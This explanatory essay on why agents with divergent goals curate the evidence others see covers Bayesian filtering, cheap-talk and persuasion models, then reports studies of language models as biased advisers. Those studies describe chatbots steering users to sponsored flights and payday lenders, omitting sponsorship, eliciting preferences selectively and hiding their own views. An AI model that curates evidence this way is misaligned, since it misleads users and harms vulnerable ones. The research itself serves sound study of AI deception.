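# Why agents with different goals curate the evidence others see

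## What curating evidence means and when it pays

People, firms and governments act on their beliefs, which depend on the evidence they see, so anyone who wants them to act differently has a reason to manage that evidence. Curating evidence means deciding which evidence another agent sees, by choosing what to produce, keep, show or block, with or without saying anything false. The agent that controls some of the evidence is the curator, and the agent that forms a belief from it and acts on that belief is the receiver. Economists have modelled this relation since the early 1980s, mostly as persuasion or disclosure, and philosophers encounter it when they ask how misleading differs from lying.

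Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on rationality and AI, gives a well-known illustration in *The Bottom Line* (2007). Two sealed boxes are up for auction, and exactly one holds a diamond. Various signs help indicate which one. For instance, boxes with diamonds carry a blue stamp more often than empty ones do. A "clever arguer" offers to argue for whichever owner pays more, and the owner of box B outbids the other. The arguer writes "box B contains the diamond" at the bottom of a page, fills the lines above with signs that favour B, and leaves out every sign that favours A. The arguer would have written the same conclusion whatever the signs were, so it is evidence only of who paid more. A curious inquirer who listed all the signs before writing down a probability would have reached a conclusion that depended on the boxes.

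The sequel, *What Evidence Filtered Evidence?* (2007), considers a harder case. The receiver cannot inspect the boxes, and the law allows the arguer to make only true statements. Each statement is now good evidence on its own, but a receiver who simply adds them up will reach whatever conclusion the arguer wants, provided there are enough signs to pick from.

### Four ways to curate without lying

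The clever arguer shows the receiver only the favourable part of the existing evidence. A curator can also withhold a piece of evidence altogether, or block the receiver's access to other people's evidence. Talgatova (2026), writing on autocrats, treats censoring news, attacking dissidents and controlling media ownership as parts of one toolkit for distorting public perception.

The remaining way to curate evidence is never to produce it. In *A Theory of Influence*, Brocas and Carrillo (2005) modelled a "leader" who can generate news at no cost but must share all of it at once with a decision-maker. The leader has no private information but can still steer the decision by choosing when to stop looking, as a committee chair does by calling a vote. USC Today, their university's news site, gave the example of a drug company that must publish every study it runs. Early trials show no short-term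 side effects, so the company runs no follow-ups. Not looking has an advantage over withholding, because a receiver who knows that a curator is withholding a result can treat the silence as a clue. That can force the curator to disclose the result, as sellers of goods sometimes find. A curator who never looked knows no more than the receiver does, so the receiver has nothing to infer.

None of the four requires a lie, at least on the usual definition. *The Definition of Lying and Deception* (Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, 2008) describes lying in the traditional sense as making a statement one believes false to another person, intending that person to believe it true. Silence is not a lie in this sense because it makes no statement, and neither is a misleading truth, because the speaker believes it. In one of the entry's examples, John asks Mary whether she has seen her ex-boyfriend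 Valentino this week. She answers that he has had mononucleosis for two weeks, which is true, but she had a date with him the night before. Some writers disagree and count any withholding meant to deceive as lying.

*Lying and Deception in Games* (Sobel, 2019) defines a message as a lie if it excludes the true state of the world, as true if it includes that state, and as the whole truth if it names only that state. A message deceives if it leaves the receiver's beliefs further from the truth than some other available message would have, so a sender can deceive without lying. Researchers who study AI systems have adopted similar distinctions. *From Hallucination to Scheming* (2026) separates fabrication from omission and from true statements that mislead by emphasis. *What People Choose Not to Say* (2026), a benchmark built on conversations, distinguishes selective withholding from evasion,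 where the speaker avoids the question.

Economic models differ in whether they allow lies. Kartik notes in *Strategic Communication with Lying Costs* that one family of models assumes hard evidence, which a curator can withhold but not fake, while the other assumes cheap talk, messages that cost nothing to send and that nobody can check. Most real cases fall between the two. Even under a rule against false statements, a curator can still use all four ways of curating.

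### What three heads are worth

How much evidence should change a receiver's beliefs depends on the filter, the rule that decides which evidence gets through. For example, a coin might land heads either 75% or 25% of the time, with both equally likely at the outset. These starting odds of 1 to 1 are the prior. Someone then shows you three heads. The likelihood ratio is the chance that you would see this if the coin were heads-biased, divided by the chance if it were tails-biased. Bayesian updating multiplies the prior odds by this ratio to give the posterior, the odds after the evidence.

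If she flipped the coin only three times, the ratio is 0.75³ / 0.25³ = 27. Odds of 27 to 1 correspond to a 96% belief that the coin is heads-biased.

Suppose instead that she flipped the coin ten times and shows three heads whenever she can. You see the same three heads as before, but you learn only that at least three of the ten flips came up heads. A heads-biased coin almost always does that, but a tails-biased coin does it 47% of the time, so the ratio is about 2.1 and your belief that the coin is heads-biased is 68%. If she flipped it twenty times and shows the same three heads, the ratio falls to about 1.1, because a tails-biased coin produces at least three heads 91% of the time. Your belief is then 52%, hardly more than you started with.

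Under another filter, the same three heads support the opposite conclusion. If she always shows every head from ten flips, and shows three, the other seven were tails, so the ratio is 1 to 81 and the belief about 1%. Davis (2019), in *Heads I Win, Tails?—Never Heard of Her*, runs a similar comparison with a slightly less biased coin and gets 89% under one reporting rule and 6% under another. Davis concludes that selective reporting never misleads a receiver who knows the rule, but can badly mislead one who is wrong about it. Even a coin that lands heads 99% of the time yields about a hundred tails in ten thousand flips, which is plenty for a reporter to mislead people who wrongly think the reporter is impartial.

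The Monty Hall puzzle illustrates the same point. You pick one of three doors, one of which hides a prize, and the host opens another to reveal an empty room. If the host always opens an empty door that you did not pick, you should switch. If he would have opened that door whatever lay behind it, switching makes no difference, and if he opens a door only when you have picked the prize, you should stay put. In *Updating Probabilities*, Grünwald and Halpern (2014) trace such puzzles to a failure to model the protocol that produced the observation. They add that the receiver may not know the probabilities needed to model it. Outside puzzles, the receiver usually does not know them, which gives curators most of their freedom to influence what the receiver concludes.

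Filtered evidence can still be informative. Three heads picked from ten flips still move a sensible belief from 50% to 68%. Selection can even make evidence more informative. *Strategic Sample Selection* (Di Tillio, Ottaviani and Sørensen, 2021) compares a random sample with the best results picked from a larger one, for a receiver who knows about the picking. When the noise is normally distributed, the best results vary less than ordinary ones, and the receiver learns more from them after correcting for their upward bias. With exponential noise, which has a fatter upper tail, he learns less. People may not make this correction so well. In *Persuasion Bias in Science*, a laboratory test of this kind of model, the subjects who played researchers behaved much as the theory predicts, but those who judged their results did not. The researchers always gained from being able to select.

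### The incentive as a sum

Whether curating pays comes down to four quantities:

incentive to curate = (value to the curator of the changed action × chance that curating changes it) − cost of curating − expected penalty

The expected penalty is the chance that someone catches the curator, multiplied by how much she loses if caught. The chance of changing the action is measured against what the receiver would have done had he seen all the evidence.

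Suppose the woman with the coin earns $100 if the receiver bets that it is heads-biased, and he bets only when his belief reaches 60%. If she shows him all ten flips, he bets when at least six are heads, which happens 47% of the time. If she instead shows him three heads whenever she can, he bets 74% of the time. Curating gains her a net 27 bets per 100 cases, worth $27 per case on average. After subtracting $2 for the trouble of sorting and $15 for a one-in-ten chance of a $150 fine, she comes out $10 ahead.

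This works even on a receiver who knows she is selecting which flips to show, because 68% is still enough for him to bet. His beliefs are right on average. When she doesn't show three heads, he infers that the coin is tails-biased, and he is wrong only in the rare cases when a heads-biased coin gave her fewer than three. But he has less information than all ten flips would give him. If the receiver needed 80% confidence to bet, one who thought she had flipped only three times would be 96% confident and still bet. One who knew about the selection would never bet, so she would have done better to show all ten flips.

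She also doesn't need to hide anything. If she flips in public and stops as soon as heads are one ahead, the receiver's belief at that point is 75%, correctly calculated. A heads-biased coin is certain to get there eventually, and a tails-biased coin gets there one time in three, so she gets her bet two times in three even though the coin is heads-biased only half the time. This is the mechanism in Brocas and Carrillo's model, where the leader weighs the chance that the next piece of news will move the receiver's belief the way she wants against the chance that it will move it the other way. When the receiver can also look, at a price, the leader's gain shrinks in proportion as that price falls, and disappears if looking is free.

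### Why divergence matters

The incentive to mislead is zero when the two agents want the same thing. The reason is a theorem that the statistician I. J. Good published in 1967, whose proof Torsell (2024), in *Janina Hosiasson and the Value of Evidence*, sets out along with its forerunners. An agent who acts without looking must pick one act for every possible result of the observation. An agent who looks first can pick the best act for each result. Choosing case by case can never do worse on average than choosing once for all cases:

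Σₖ maxⱼ f(j, k) ≥ maxⱼ Σₖ f(j, k)

Here f(j, k) is the expected payoff of act j when the result is k, weighted by the chance of that result. If a correct guess about the coin pays $100, a blind guess is worth $50 on average, a guess after one flip $75, and a guess after three flips about $84. A curator who receives the same payoff as the receiver therefore loses $25 on average by hiding the flip from a receiver who would otherwise see one. She gains nothing by misleading him, and the costs and penalties add to her loss.

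The theorem assumes that evidence takes no time or effort to get and use, and that the receiver handles it correctly. When these assumptions fail, even a friend who shares your goals may curate. They may cut a long report down to a page to save you time, or not mention a false alarm because you would panic. A curator whose goals conflict with yours would give the same reasons.

Divergence is the distance between the action the curator wants from the receiver and the action the receiver would choose if fully informed. Misleading the receiver can benefit the curator only if there is some divergence, and even then it may not. *Truth Revelation, Information Hiding, or Misinformation* (Kazıklı, Gezici and Yüksel, 2026) proves that a curator who announces a filter and sticks to it reveals everything when the two have identical payoffs and nothing when their payoffs are exactly opposed. Between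 these extremes, the result depends on the details. *Information Revelation Through Signalling* (2022) gives an example with three possible states, 0, 1 and 2, in which the curator would like the receiver to mistake 0 for 2. To do that, the curator must send the same message for both states, but given the receiver's best response to that message, the curator does better by revealing all three. The curator also gains nothing by misleading in the example of the coin with the 80% bar, or when the fine is large enough.

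Receivers seem to understand much of this. *Rational vigilance of intentions and incentives guides learning from advice* models an adviser's motive much as the sum does, as the reward from each action times the chance that the listener takes it, with some weight on the listener's own reward. In its first experiment, 626 American adults judged recommendations of a credit card, a house or a medicine from advisers who stood to gain more or less. Their trust fell as the adviser's reward rose, but fell less when they thought the adviser cared about them. In the second experiment, with 555 people, adviser and listener gained together, and a larger reward raised trust. This reversal suggests that people object to the conflict of interest rather than to the reward itself, though both experiments used imagined scenarios and measured what listeners infer, not what advisers do.

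Four claims build on this sum, and the nine cases that follow test them:

- The incentive to curate comes from divergent goals, and tends to grow as the goals move further apart.
- It grows with the curator's power over the receiver's choices and with the curator's access to information that the receiver lacks.
- It carries over from individuals to organisations, including those whose members mostly mean to be honest.
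- It supports open information norms, meaning a shared expectation that evidence is available to everyone unless there is a stated reason to close it.

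## A biased adviser, from the basic model to chatbots with sponsors

Economists use a simple game to isolate the effect of differing goals. An adviser knows a number that a receiver doesn't. The receiver must choose an action and wants it to match the number, but the adviser wants it to be somewhat higher. A financial adviser who earns commission on risky funds is in roughly this position, if the number is the share of a client's savings that should be in those funds.

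*Strategic Information Transmission* (Crawford and Sobel, 1982) works out how much the adviser can convey when she and the person she advises are both fully rational and her words are cheap talk, with no hard evidence behind them. A single parameter sets how far their goals diverge, and the model makes an exact prediction for each value, so it is a good first test of the claim that curating comes from divergent goals.

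### How much a biased adviser can convey

In the standard worked example, the number, or state, ω is equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 1. The receiver chooses an action a and loses (a − ω)², so he wants a = ω. The adviser loses (a − ω − b)², where b is the divergence, so she wants a = ω + b. Both of them know b.

Suppose the adviser wants an action 0.12 higher than the receiver does (b = 0.12), and the receiver believes any number he hears. An adviser who sees 0.50 wants an action of 0.62, so she says "0.62". If the receiver expects this and subtracts 0.12, she does better by saying "0.74", and he has to subtract more. Under any code that reveals the exact number she saw, the adviser gains by sending the message for a higher number, so no such code is stable.

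Vague statements can remain credible because they prevent the adviser from exaggerating only slightly. If the only words in use are "low" and "high", an adviser with a low number who says "high" pushes the action much further than she wants, so she does better by telling the truth. Crawford and Sobel proved that in every equilibrium of the game, the adviser divides the range of possible numbers into intervals and reveals only which interval contains hers.

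The lengths of the intervals follow from b. Call them ℓ₁, ℓ₂ and so on, starting from the bottom.

1. A receiver who knows only the interval chooses its midpoint, which minimises his average squared error.
2. At the boundary t between two neighbouring intervals, the adviser must be indifferent between the two messages. If she preferred the upper one, she would also prefer it for states slightly below t, and would send the wrong message there. Her ideal action, t + b, must therefore lie exactly halfway between the two midpoints.
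3. The midpoints are t − ℓⱼ/2 and t + ℓⱼ₊₁/2, and halfway between them is t + (ℓⱼ₊₁ − ℓⱼ)/4. Setting this equal to t + b gives

ℓⱼ₊₁ = ℓⱼ + 4b

Each interval is 4b longer than the one below it. The adviser's statements are vaguest at the top of the range because she is always tempted to say "high".

The lengths of N intervals must add up to 1, so Nℓ₁ + 2bN(N − 1) = 1. The first interval must have a positive length, which requires 2bN(N − 1) < 1. The largest N that satisfies this is

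N = ⌈−½ + ½√(1 + 2/b)⌉

where the brackets mean rounding up to a whole number. For b = 0.04, for example, N(N − 1) has to be less than 12.5. Four intervals fit, since 4 × 3 = 12, and five do not.

| Divergence b | Most intervals possible | Upper ends of the intervals |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 7 | 0.02, 0.09, 0.19, 0.33, 0.51, 0.74, 1 |
| 0.04 | 4 | 0.01, 0.18, 0.51, 1 |
| 0.08 | 3 | 0.01, 0.35, 1 |
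| 0.12 | 2 | 0.26, 1 |

Once b reaches 0.25, the adviser can convey nothing. The second interval would have to be longer than the first by 4b, which is now at least the whole range. If the adviser said "low" only when the state was almost exactly 0, the receiver would respond to "low" with an action near 0 and to "high" with an action near 0.5. An adviser who sees a state of 0 wants an action of b, and if b is more than 0.25, that is closer to 0.5 than to 0, so she would say "high" instead. The receiver therefore ignores her and chooses 0.5, although the two still agree that a higher state calls for a higher action.

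Less informative equilibria also exist, including one for every value of b in which the receiver ignores everything the adviser says. Under some further assumptions, Crawford and Sobel showed that before the adviser learns the state, both people prefer the equilibrium with the most intervals. Under the same assumptions, the receiver does better in this equilibrium as their preferences converge. The partition theorem still holds, but *Corrigendum to Crawford and Sobel (1982) “Strategic Information Transmission”* (Kono and Kandori, 2021) identifies incorrect statements in its original proof and gives a correct proof.

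The adviser's bias hurts her as well as the receiver. At b = 0.12, the receiver's average loss is about 0.035 with two intervals, compared with 0.083 if he guesses blindly and zero if he knows the state. The adviser's average loss is always the receiver's plus b², so it is about 0.050 with two intervals and would be 0.014 if he knew the state. She would therefore gain by committing to honesty in advance. Without that commitment, she is tempted to exaggerate each time she sees a state, and the receiver allows for this, which leaves both of them worse off.

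### People reveal more than the theory allows

Experimenters have tested this game with people since the 1990s. Cai and Wang (2006), in *Overcommunication in strategic information transmission games*, used a version with five possible states and varied the gap between the two players' preferences. Senders conveyed less as the gap widened, as Crawford and Sobel had predicted. But they consistently conveyed more than even the most informative equilibrium allows, and receivers relied on the messages more than they should have. Average payoffs were still very close to the prediction.

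Senders usually add something to the true value, so the receiver can work out roughly what it is. In *Numeric vs. Natural Language Messages in Experimental Cheap Talk Games*, Minozzi and Woon (2025) suspected that this pattern was partly due to the design of the experiments. Most experiments make the sender pick a number, and it is hard to be vague with a number. They recruited 74 people, mostly undergraduates at the University of Pittsburgh, and had some senders choose a number on a slider while others typed whatever they liked. The state ran from −100 to 100, and the sender wanted the action to be 40 or 80 points higher than the state. On a scale from 0 to 1, those gaps are b = 0.2 and b = 0.4, and in theory the sender can't convey any information with the larger gap.

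Free text made the excess larger. The correlation between the state and the receiver's action was 0.47 with numbers and 0.64 with text. Receivers missed the state by an average of 43.6 points with numbers and 39.0 with text, while someone who always chose 0 would miss by about 50. Narrowing the gap from 80 to 40 still brought actions closer to the state, by about 13 points with numbers and 17 with text. Senders received most of the extra money from free text.

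These experiments support the simplest form of the first claim, that people tell each other less when they want different things, but they support the mechanism less strongly. Minozzi and Woon point out that the same decline could come from rules of thumb unrelated to equilibrium. If senders exaggerate more when the gap between goals is wider, and receivers correct for this imperfectly, less information gets through even if nobody thinks about intervals.

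### Language models in the adviser's seat

In *Truthful AI Advisors* (June 2026), Hasani Balyani, Mousavi Davoudi and colleagues gave the adviser's role to eight large language models, the kind of system behind chatbots. In each of the 39,569 logged calls, a model saw the state, the value of b and the payoff rule, and wrote one message to the receiver. The receiver was a statistical procedure that used the logged messages to estimate which state had usually led to each one.

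They scored the messages on a scale from 0 to 1, where 0 means a message gives no information and 1 means it always reveals which twentieth of the range contains the state. The averages below leave out Llama-3.3-70B, which broke the required format in 16.4% of its replies.

| Divergence b | Score in the most informative equilibrium | Average score of the models |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.000 | 0.996 |
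| 0.01 | 0.529 | 0.960 |
| 0.04 | 0.327 | 0.907 |
| 0.08 | 0.221 | 0.852 |
| 0.12 | 0.183 | 0.815 |

Like people, the models revealed less as their bias b rose, but the decline was small. At b = 0.12 their messages still carried about four and a half times as much information as the equilibrium allows, because the models typically stated the truth plus their bias. With a state of 0.50 and b = 0.12, the typical message was 0.62. At b = 0.01, 99.5% of the reports fell within 0.002 of the state plus b.

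A receiver who knew that the models added b to the state could subtract it and recover the state almost exactly, so in that respect the reports were close to honest. But a receiver who took the number at face value would choose exactly the action the adviser wanted. As with the three heads in the coin example, the effect depends on whether the receiver knows the rule.

The number itself may also be false. If "0.62" means that the state is 0.62, it is a lie by Sobel's definition because it excludes the true state, but it could also be a request, meaning "please choose 0.62". The experiment doesn't settle which meaning is right. The instructions made little difference to how much the models revealed. Of the three main prompts, one was neutral, one told the model to maximise its own payoff, and one stressed accurate and honest communication. The 99.5% figure pools all three, so asking for honesty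 did not stop the models from adding the bias.

Another limitation of this experiment is that being vague increased a model's loss. The statistical receiver had already learned each sender's pattern, so a model that revealed everything lost only b², or 0.014 at b = 0.12, while one that stated only which of the two equilibrium intervals applied would have lost about 0.050. When the researchers told the models how many intervals the equilibrium has, the four reasoning models, which work through a problem before answering, stated a correct interval in 20% to 99% of their messages. The other four almost never did. Across all eight, the hint raised the model's own loss in 29 of 32 comparisons. Hasani Balyani and colleagues conclude that the models have some strategic ability but did not use it unprompted, and that the results don't show what the models would do where vagueness reduces their loss.

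Even the models' ability to solve this game is uncertain, because the solution is well known and they may be remembering it rather than working it out. In a further test, the researchers gave the models a false hint, an interval count that is impossible in equilibrium. Gemini 3.5 Flash ignored the hint and stated the true partition in 9% to 35% of its messages. No other model did so in more than 2%.

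### Chatbots with a sponsor

Advertising gives chatbots a less artificial conflict of interest. OpenAI began piloting ads in ChatGPT in January 2026, and the pilot reportedly reached annualised revenue of about $100 million within six weeks (Maier, Sopa and colleagues, 2026, *Just Ask for a Table*). That April, *Ads in AI Chatbots?* (Wu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) tested how 23 models behave when the company that runs them favours some products.

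In their main experiment, the model is a booking assistant on a travel site. Its system prompt, the standing instructions an operator gives a model before any user arrives, names some airlines as sponsors and suggests, but does not require, giving them priority. A user then asks for a flight, and the model can choose between a cheaper one and a sponsored one at nearly twice the price. The researchers picked the sponsors at random in each trial so that a model's preference for a particular airline could not explain the results.

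Eighteen of the 23 models recommended the expensive sponsored flight more than half the time. On average, they recommended it to 64% of users whose messages suggested they were well off and 49% of those who seemed poor.

In a second experiment, the user had already chosen a flight with an airline that was not a sponsor and asked the model to book it. Every model sometimes brought up a sponsored alternative anyway, and Grok 4.1 Fast always did. Wu and colleagues then looked at what the models left out when they did this. The rates for five of the newer models, averaged over the conditions in each test, show how little one kind of behaviour predicts another:

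| Model | Recommended the sponsored flight | Left out its price | Left out that it was sponsored |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.1 Fast | 83% | 0% | 37% |
| Qwen 3 Next | 70% | 24% | 69% |
| GPT-5.1 | 50% | 3% | 89% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 37% | 0% | 70% |
| Claude 4.5 Opus | 28% | 0% | 98% |

Claude 4.5 Opus was the least likely of the five to recommend the sponsored flight, but when it mentioned a sponsored alternative, it almost never disclosed the sponsorship. Grok did nearly the opposite. The models that often hid the price were mostly older or weaker ones, such as GPT-3.5, which hid it 92% of the time, though Qwen 3 Next was an exception among the newer models. Averaged over all models tested, replies left out the price 21% of the time and the sponsorship 65%.

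The researchers found no false statements about either flight's cost, duration or stopovers. This is the same kind of curation that the clever arguer used with the diamond boxes. Some models also described the sponsored flight more positively than the one the user had asked for. Grok 4.1 Fast did this about 96% of the time. Sponsorship was assigned at random, so the sponsored flight could have deserved the more positive description in at most half the cases, even ignoring its higher price.

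When a user asked for help with a maths problem and the sponsors were study services, every model solved the problem, and some then promoted a sponsor. But when the user was in financial trouble and the sponsors were payday lenders, which make short-term loans at very high cost, every model in that test except Claude 4.5 Opus recommended them at least 60% of the time. The system prompt included an instruction to promote sponsors only where this was necessary for the user's benefit.

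### Rerunning the test, and asking for a table

Maier and colleagues repeated these experiments in May 2026 with ten open-weight models, whose files anyone can download, and two older OpenAI models. Their first attempt, built from the published description alone, produced badly wrong numbers. Like Wu and colleagues in some of their tests, they used another language model as a judge to classify the replies, and most of the trouble was in that step:

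- They allowed the judge too little text. It spent its whole allowance on hidden reasoning and returned nothing, so the rate of sponsored recommendations read 4.7% when it should have been around 65%.
- Several models put their answer in a field meant for reasoning. The software stored an empty reply, and the judge never saw the answer.
- The judge could read the models' private reasoning, which repeated the phrase "Sponsoring Partners" from the system prompt. It counted this as telling the user, and the rate of hidden sponsorship read 3% when the original paper had about 96%.

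None of these would have been visible in a table of results. The first would have suggested that models mostly ignore sponsors, and the third that they nearly always disclose them. Hasani Balyani and colleagues had a similar problem in their benchmark. The original software parsed the message "Interval 7" as the number 7, so it scored GPT-5.5 as almost uninformative even though the model was stating the exact seven-interval partition. Even after the repairs, three judges put the rate of sponsored recommendations in the same set of replies at 47%, 65% and 71%.

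The main findings held. When scored by the strictest judge, which Wu and colleagues had also used, the ten open-weight models recommended the sponsored flight 46.9% of the time and the two OpenAI models 53%. All ten open-weight models favoured the sponsor more often with richer users. The two OpenAI models mentioned a payday lender to a user in financial distress in all 200 trials.

Maier and colleagues then tried four short additions to the user's own message:

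| What the user adds | Sponsored recommendations, ten open-weight models |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 46.9% |
| Act as my independent travel adviser | 20.1% |
| Disregard instructions to favour sponsors | 3.7% |
| Pick the cheapest flight with an acceptable schedule | 2.4% |
| List all flights in a neutral table, then pick the cheapest acceptable one | 1.0% |

When the user asked for a table, the two OpenAI models never recommended the sponsored flight in 200 trials. The request also told the model to pick the cheapest acceptable flight, and that instruction worked nearly as well without a table. Although the paper's title credits the table, much of the effect probably comes from the user stating what counts as a good choice, which leaves the model little room to weigh the sponsor's interests. The table also lets the user see the prices and check the choice.

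This remedy works only for people who know they need it and can say what they want. Someone who asks for help with debt may be unable to do either. The remedy also does little if the curating happens earlier in the conversation. In *Selective Elicitation as a Commercial Influence Channel*, Li (2026) built a simulated shopping assistant in which one model asks the customer a question and a second model, which has no information about any sponsor, makes the recommendation. Suppose the sponsored headphones are far more comfortable than their rival, the rival is far better in some other respect, and the two have equal battery life. The assistant asks whether comfort or battery life matters more. A customer who cares most about the rival's strong point may still truthfully answer "comfort", and the second model then recommends the sponsored pair.

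In Li's 40 test cases, the second model chose the sponsored product 40% of the time after a neutral question, and 70% of the time when the first model had instructions to leave out the rival's strength. When Li told the first model only that the platform would benefit from a sale and that it should stay helpful, the rate remained at 40%. So the method works when a model is instructed to use it, but this small test gives no sign that models adopt it when they are only told about the platform's interest. The manipulation would be hard to detect from the final answer. A judge model checked 20 of the manipulated answers and rated all of them consistent with the visible evidence, although five were clearly worse for the simulated customer. The missing evidence concerned what the customer wanted, and nobody had asked for it.

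Li's customers were simulated too, but Li also describes two experiments by Salvi and colleagues with 2,012 real participants. A chatbot that argued for randomly chosen sponsored e-books got more people to select them than ordinary search placement did. When participants chose between keeping the book and taking $1, their choices showed no significant drop in how much they valued it. The experiments therefore show that this kind of persuasion changes what people buy, but not that it harmed the buyers.

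### Advice on questions with no right answer

A model can also tilt its advice without a sponsor. In *Advising or Convincing?* (November 2026), Pradhan, Fore and colleagues put 220 contested questions to six models, on topics from public policy and moral dilemmas to etiquette and choices between software tools. They first asked each question several times, forcing the model to pick a side, and treated its usual pick as its position. Then, in fresh conversations, they asked it to argue for a given side or to help a user who already leaned one way.

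All six models could argue either side at nearly full strength, with almost no trace of which side they had picked themselves. Their picks did affect their replies when a user asked for help in thinking a question through. The replies one-sidedly criticised the user's position 46% of the time when the user leaned against the model's side, and 16% of the time when the user leaned towards it. They one-sidedly praised the opposing side 36% of the time in the first case and 4% in the second. In 85% of the critical replies, the model did not disclose that it had a view of its own.

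Qwen3.8-27B, for example, picked REST over GraphQL, a rival way for programs to request data from each other. It wrote a strong case for GraphQL when a user asked for one, but made a case for REST when a user who leaned towards GraphQL asked for help deciding.

The models differed most on public policy. Ministral 14B, Qwen3.8-27B and GPT-5.6 Terra mostly agreed with the user's existing view, while Grok 4.6 argued for its own. Claude Sonnet 5 and Muse Glimmer 30B reached no verdict in about 88% of their replies, but apparently for different reasons. When forced to choose, Muse took a strong position on 73% of the policy questions and Claude on only 4%. Muse therefore had views to disclose, but it never did so in 282 policy replies.

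A model can go along with the user and still have a position of its own. For the three open-weight models, Pradhan and colleagues trained a probe, a simple classifier that reads a model's internal activity. On policy questions, Ministral followed the user's lean almost completely, yet the probe identified Ministral's own side 88% of the time, compared with 53% for a baseline guess. When the researchers pushed the internal activity in the opposite direction, the advice reversed in two of the three models, so the position was helping to produce the advice in at least those two.

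How much of this counts as curating is debatable. A friend who thinks you are making a mistake will also criticise your plan more than one who agrees with you, and may be right to. On a contested moral question, nobody knows what a fully informed user would choose, so the gap between 46% and 16% is not evidence that the advice led users away from that choice. The lack of disclosure is a stronger objection, because users can correct for one-sided advice more easily when the adviser admits to having a side. Claude Sonnet 5 admitted this in 42% of its critical replies and Grok 4.6 in 1%, so training can evidently produce either habit. All these figures come from judge models and a single English prompt for each kind of request.

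### Does obeying an operator count as a divergent goal?

In the game, the adviser wants a higher action because she gains from it, but a booking assistant gains nothing when a user buys the expensive flight and may only be following instructions. If so, the sponsor experiments measure obedience, and it is unclear whether they bear on the first claim.

Much of the evidence suggests that the models recommend sponsored options because they are instructed to. Telling the open-weight models to disregard the sponsorship instruction cut sponsored recommendations from 46.9% to 3.7%, so the instruction accounts for nearly all of them. An agent that wanted the company's money should also respond to the size of the commission. When Maier and colleagues raised the commission from 1% to 20% of the ticket price, GPT-3.5's rate of sponsored recommendations changed by at most 7 percentage points. Raising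 the user's wealth from $500 to $200,000 changed it by about 80 points. Wu and colleagues also found that the models they tested responded more consistently to the user's finances than to the commission.

Wu and colleagues nonetheless argue that this is more than instruction-following. Their prompt left the decision to the model, so they interpret each model's choices as its default way of weighing the company against the user. The payday loan results support this interpretation, because Claude 4.5 Opus had the same instruction as the other models and almost never followed it.

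The curator can be the operator and its model taken together, so its goals can diverge from the user's even if the model wants nothing. A shop assistant on a fixed wage may not care which brand customers buy, but still steer them to the one the manager prefers. The customers then see a selection made to further someone else's goal, and should discount it as they would if the manager were serving them. If so, the sponsor experiments support the first claim, with the company's goal as the one that diverges. They support it only as a claim about whether goals diverge, not how far, since increasing the company's stake had so little effect. They provide very little evidence about whether language models have goals of their own.

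How easily an operator can remove a chatbot's goal depends on where the goal came from. A goal that came from the operator's instruction should disappear when the instruction changes, and for many models it partly did. In the replication, GPT-4o's rate of sponsored recommendations fell from 45% to 26% when the system prompt told it to serve only the customer. In the original experiments, however, GPT-5.1 and GPT-5 Mini recommended the sponsored flight more often under the same kind of instruction, frequently above 90% of the time, and Wu and colleagues have no explanation for this. The tilt that Pradhan and colleagues measured didn't come from an operator's instruction, so an operator couldn't remove it by deleting one.

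## A prosecutor, a defence lawyer and a judge

The adviser in Crawford and Sobel's game controls only her own words. A prosecutor has more power because he also decides what evidence to gather. He chooses whom to subpoena, which forensic tests to order and what to ask an expert witness. In *Bayesian Persuasion*, Kamenica and Gentzkow (2011) worked out how much he gains from this control when the judge knows exactly what the prosecutor is doing.

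In their example, 30% of defendants are guilty, and both the prosecutor and the judge know this. The judge wants to convict the guilty and acquit the innocent. She minds both mistakes equally, so she convicts whenever guilt is at least as likely as innocence. The prosecutor wants a conviction whether or not the defendant is guilty. He picks an investigation before he knows the facts. The judge sees which one he picked, and the law requires him to report the full result truthfully.

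### Sixty convictions from thirty guilty defendants

With no evidence, the judge convicts nobody, since each defendant is probably innocent. If the investigation always uncovers the truth, she convicts the 30 guilty people in every 100. The prosecutor can double that number by choosing a worse investigation, one that incriminates every guilty defendant and also three in seven of the innocent. When the judge sees an incriminating result, her belief in guilt is

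(0.3 × 1) / (0.3 × 1 + 0.7 × 3/7) = 0.3 / 0.6 = 0.5

This is just enough for her to convict. The investigation incriminates 30 guilty and 30 innocent people, and she convicts all 60. (If she acquitted on a tie, the prosecutor would incriminate slightly fewer innocent people and get almost the same result.)

The prosecutor can't get more than 60% of defendants convicted. Suppose the judge convicts a share p of all defendants. She convicts only when she believes the probability of guilt is at least 0.5, and her beliefs are correct on average, so at least half of those she convicts are guilty. Only 30% of defendants are guilty, so 0.5p ≤ 0.3 and p ≤ 0.6. The best investigation reaches this limit by leaving the judge exactly 50% sure of guilt whenever she convicts, and by ensuring that she acquits no one who is guilty.

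| Per 100 defendants | Convictions | Innocent people convicted | Correct verdicts |
|---|---|---|---|
| No evidence | 0 | 0 | 70 |
| Full disclosure | 30 | 0 | 100 |
| The prosecutor's best investigation | 60 | 30 | 70 |

The judge gets 70 verdicts right with the prosecutor's evidence, the same number she would get right with no evidence. The results are informative, since they move her belief from 30% to either 0% or 50%, but they don't help her get more verdicts right.

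A stricter judge is harder to exploit. If she convicts only when her belief in guilt is at least q, the same argument limits the share of defendants convicted to 0.3/q. At q = 0.9, that is 33 convictions in 100 cases, about three of them of innocent people, so the prosecutor loses most of the gain from curating. The judge could also gather evidence herself. Kamenica and Gentzkow point out that when her belief is exactly one half, even a small amount of extra evidence would help her, so the figure of 60 convictions depends on the prosecutor being her only source.

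### When the prosecutor cares who is guilty

Now suppose that the prosecutor values convicting a guilty person at 1 and an innocent one at c. Full disclosure earns him 0.3 per defendant. The investigation above earns him 0.3 for the guilty people it convicts plus 0.3c for the innocent ones, so

gain from curating = 0.3c

When c is 1, as in the original example, the prosecutor gains 0.3. When c is zero, he gains nothing. When c is negative, meaning he dislikes convicting innocent people, he does best by revealing everything. This supports the first claim, that the incentive comes from divergent goals.

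The amount of curating doesn't shrink in the same way, though. The same investigation is best for every c above zero, so without a deterrent, a prosecutor with c = 0.01 will get as many innocent people convicted as one with c = 1. But the first prosecutor is easier to deter. He gains only 0.003 per defendant, so a penalty worth 0.01 per defendant would stop him, while it would have no effect on the second.

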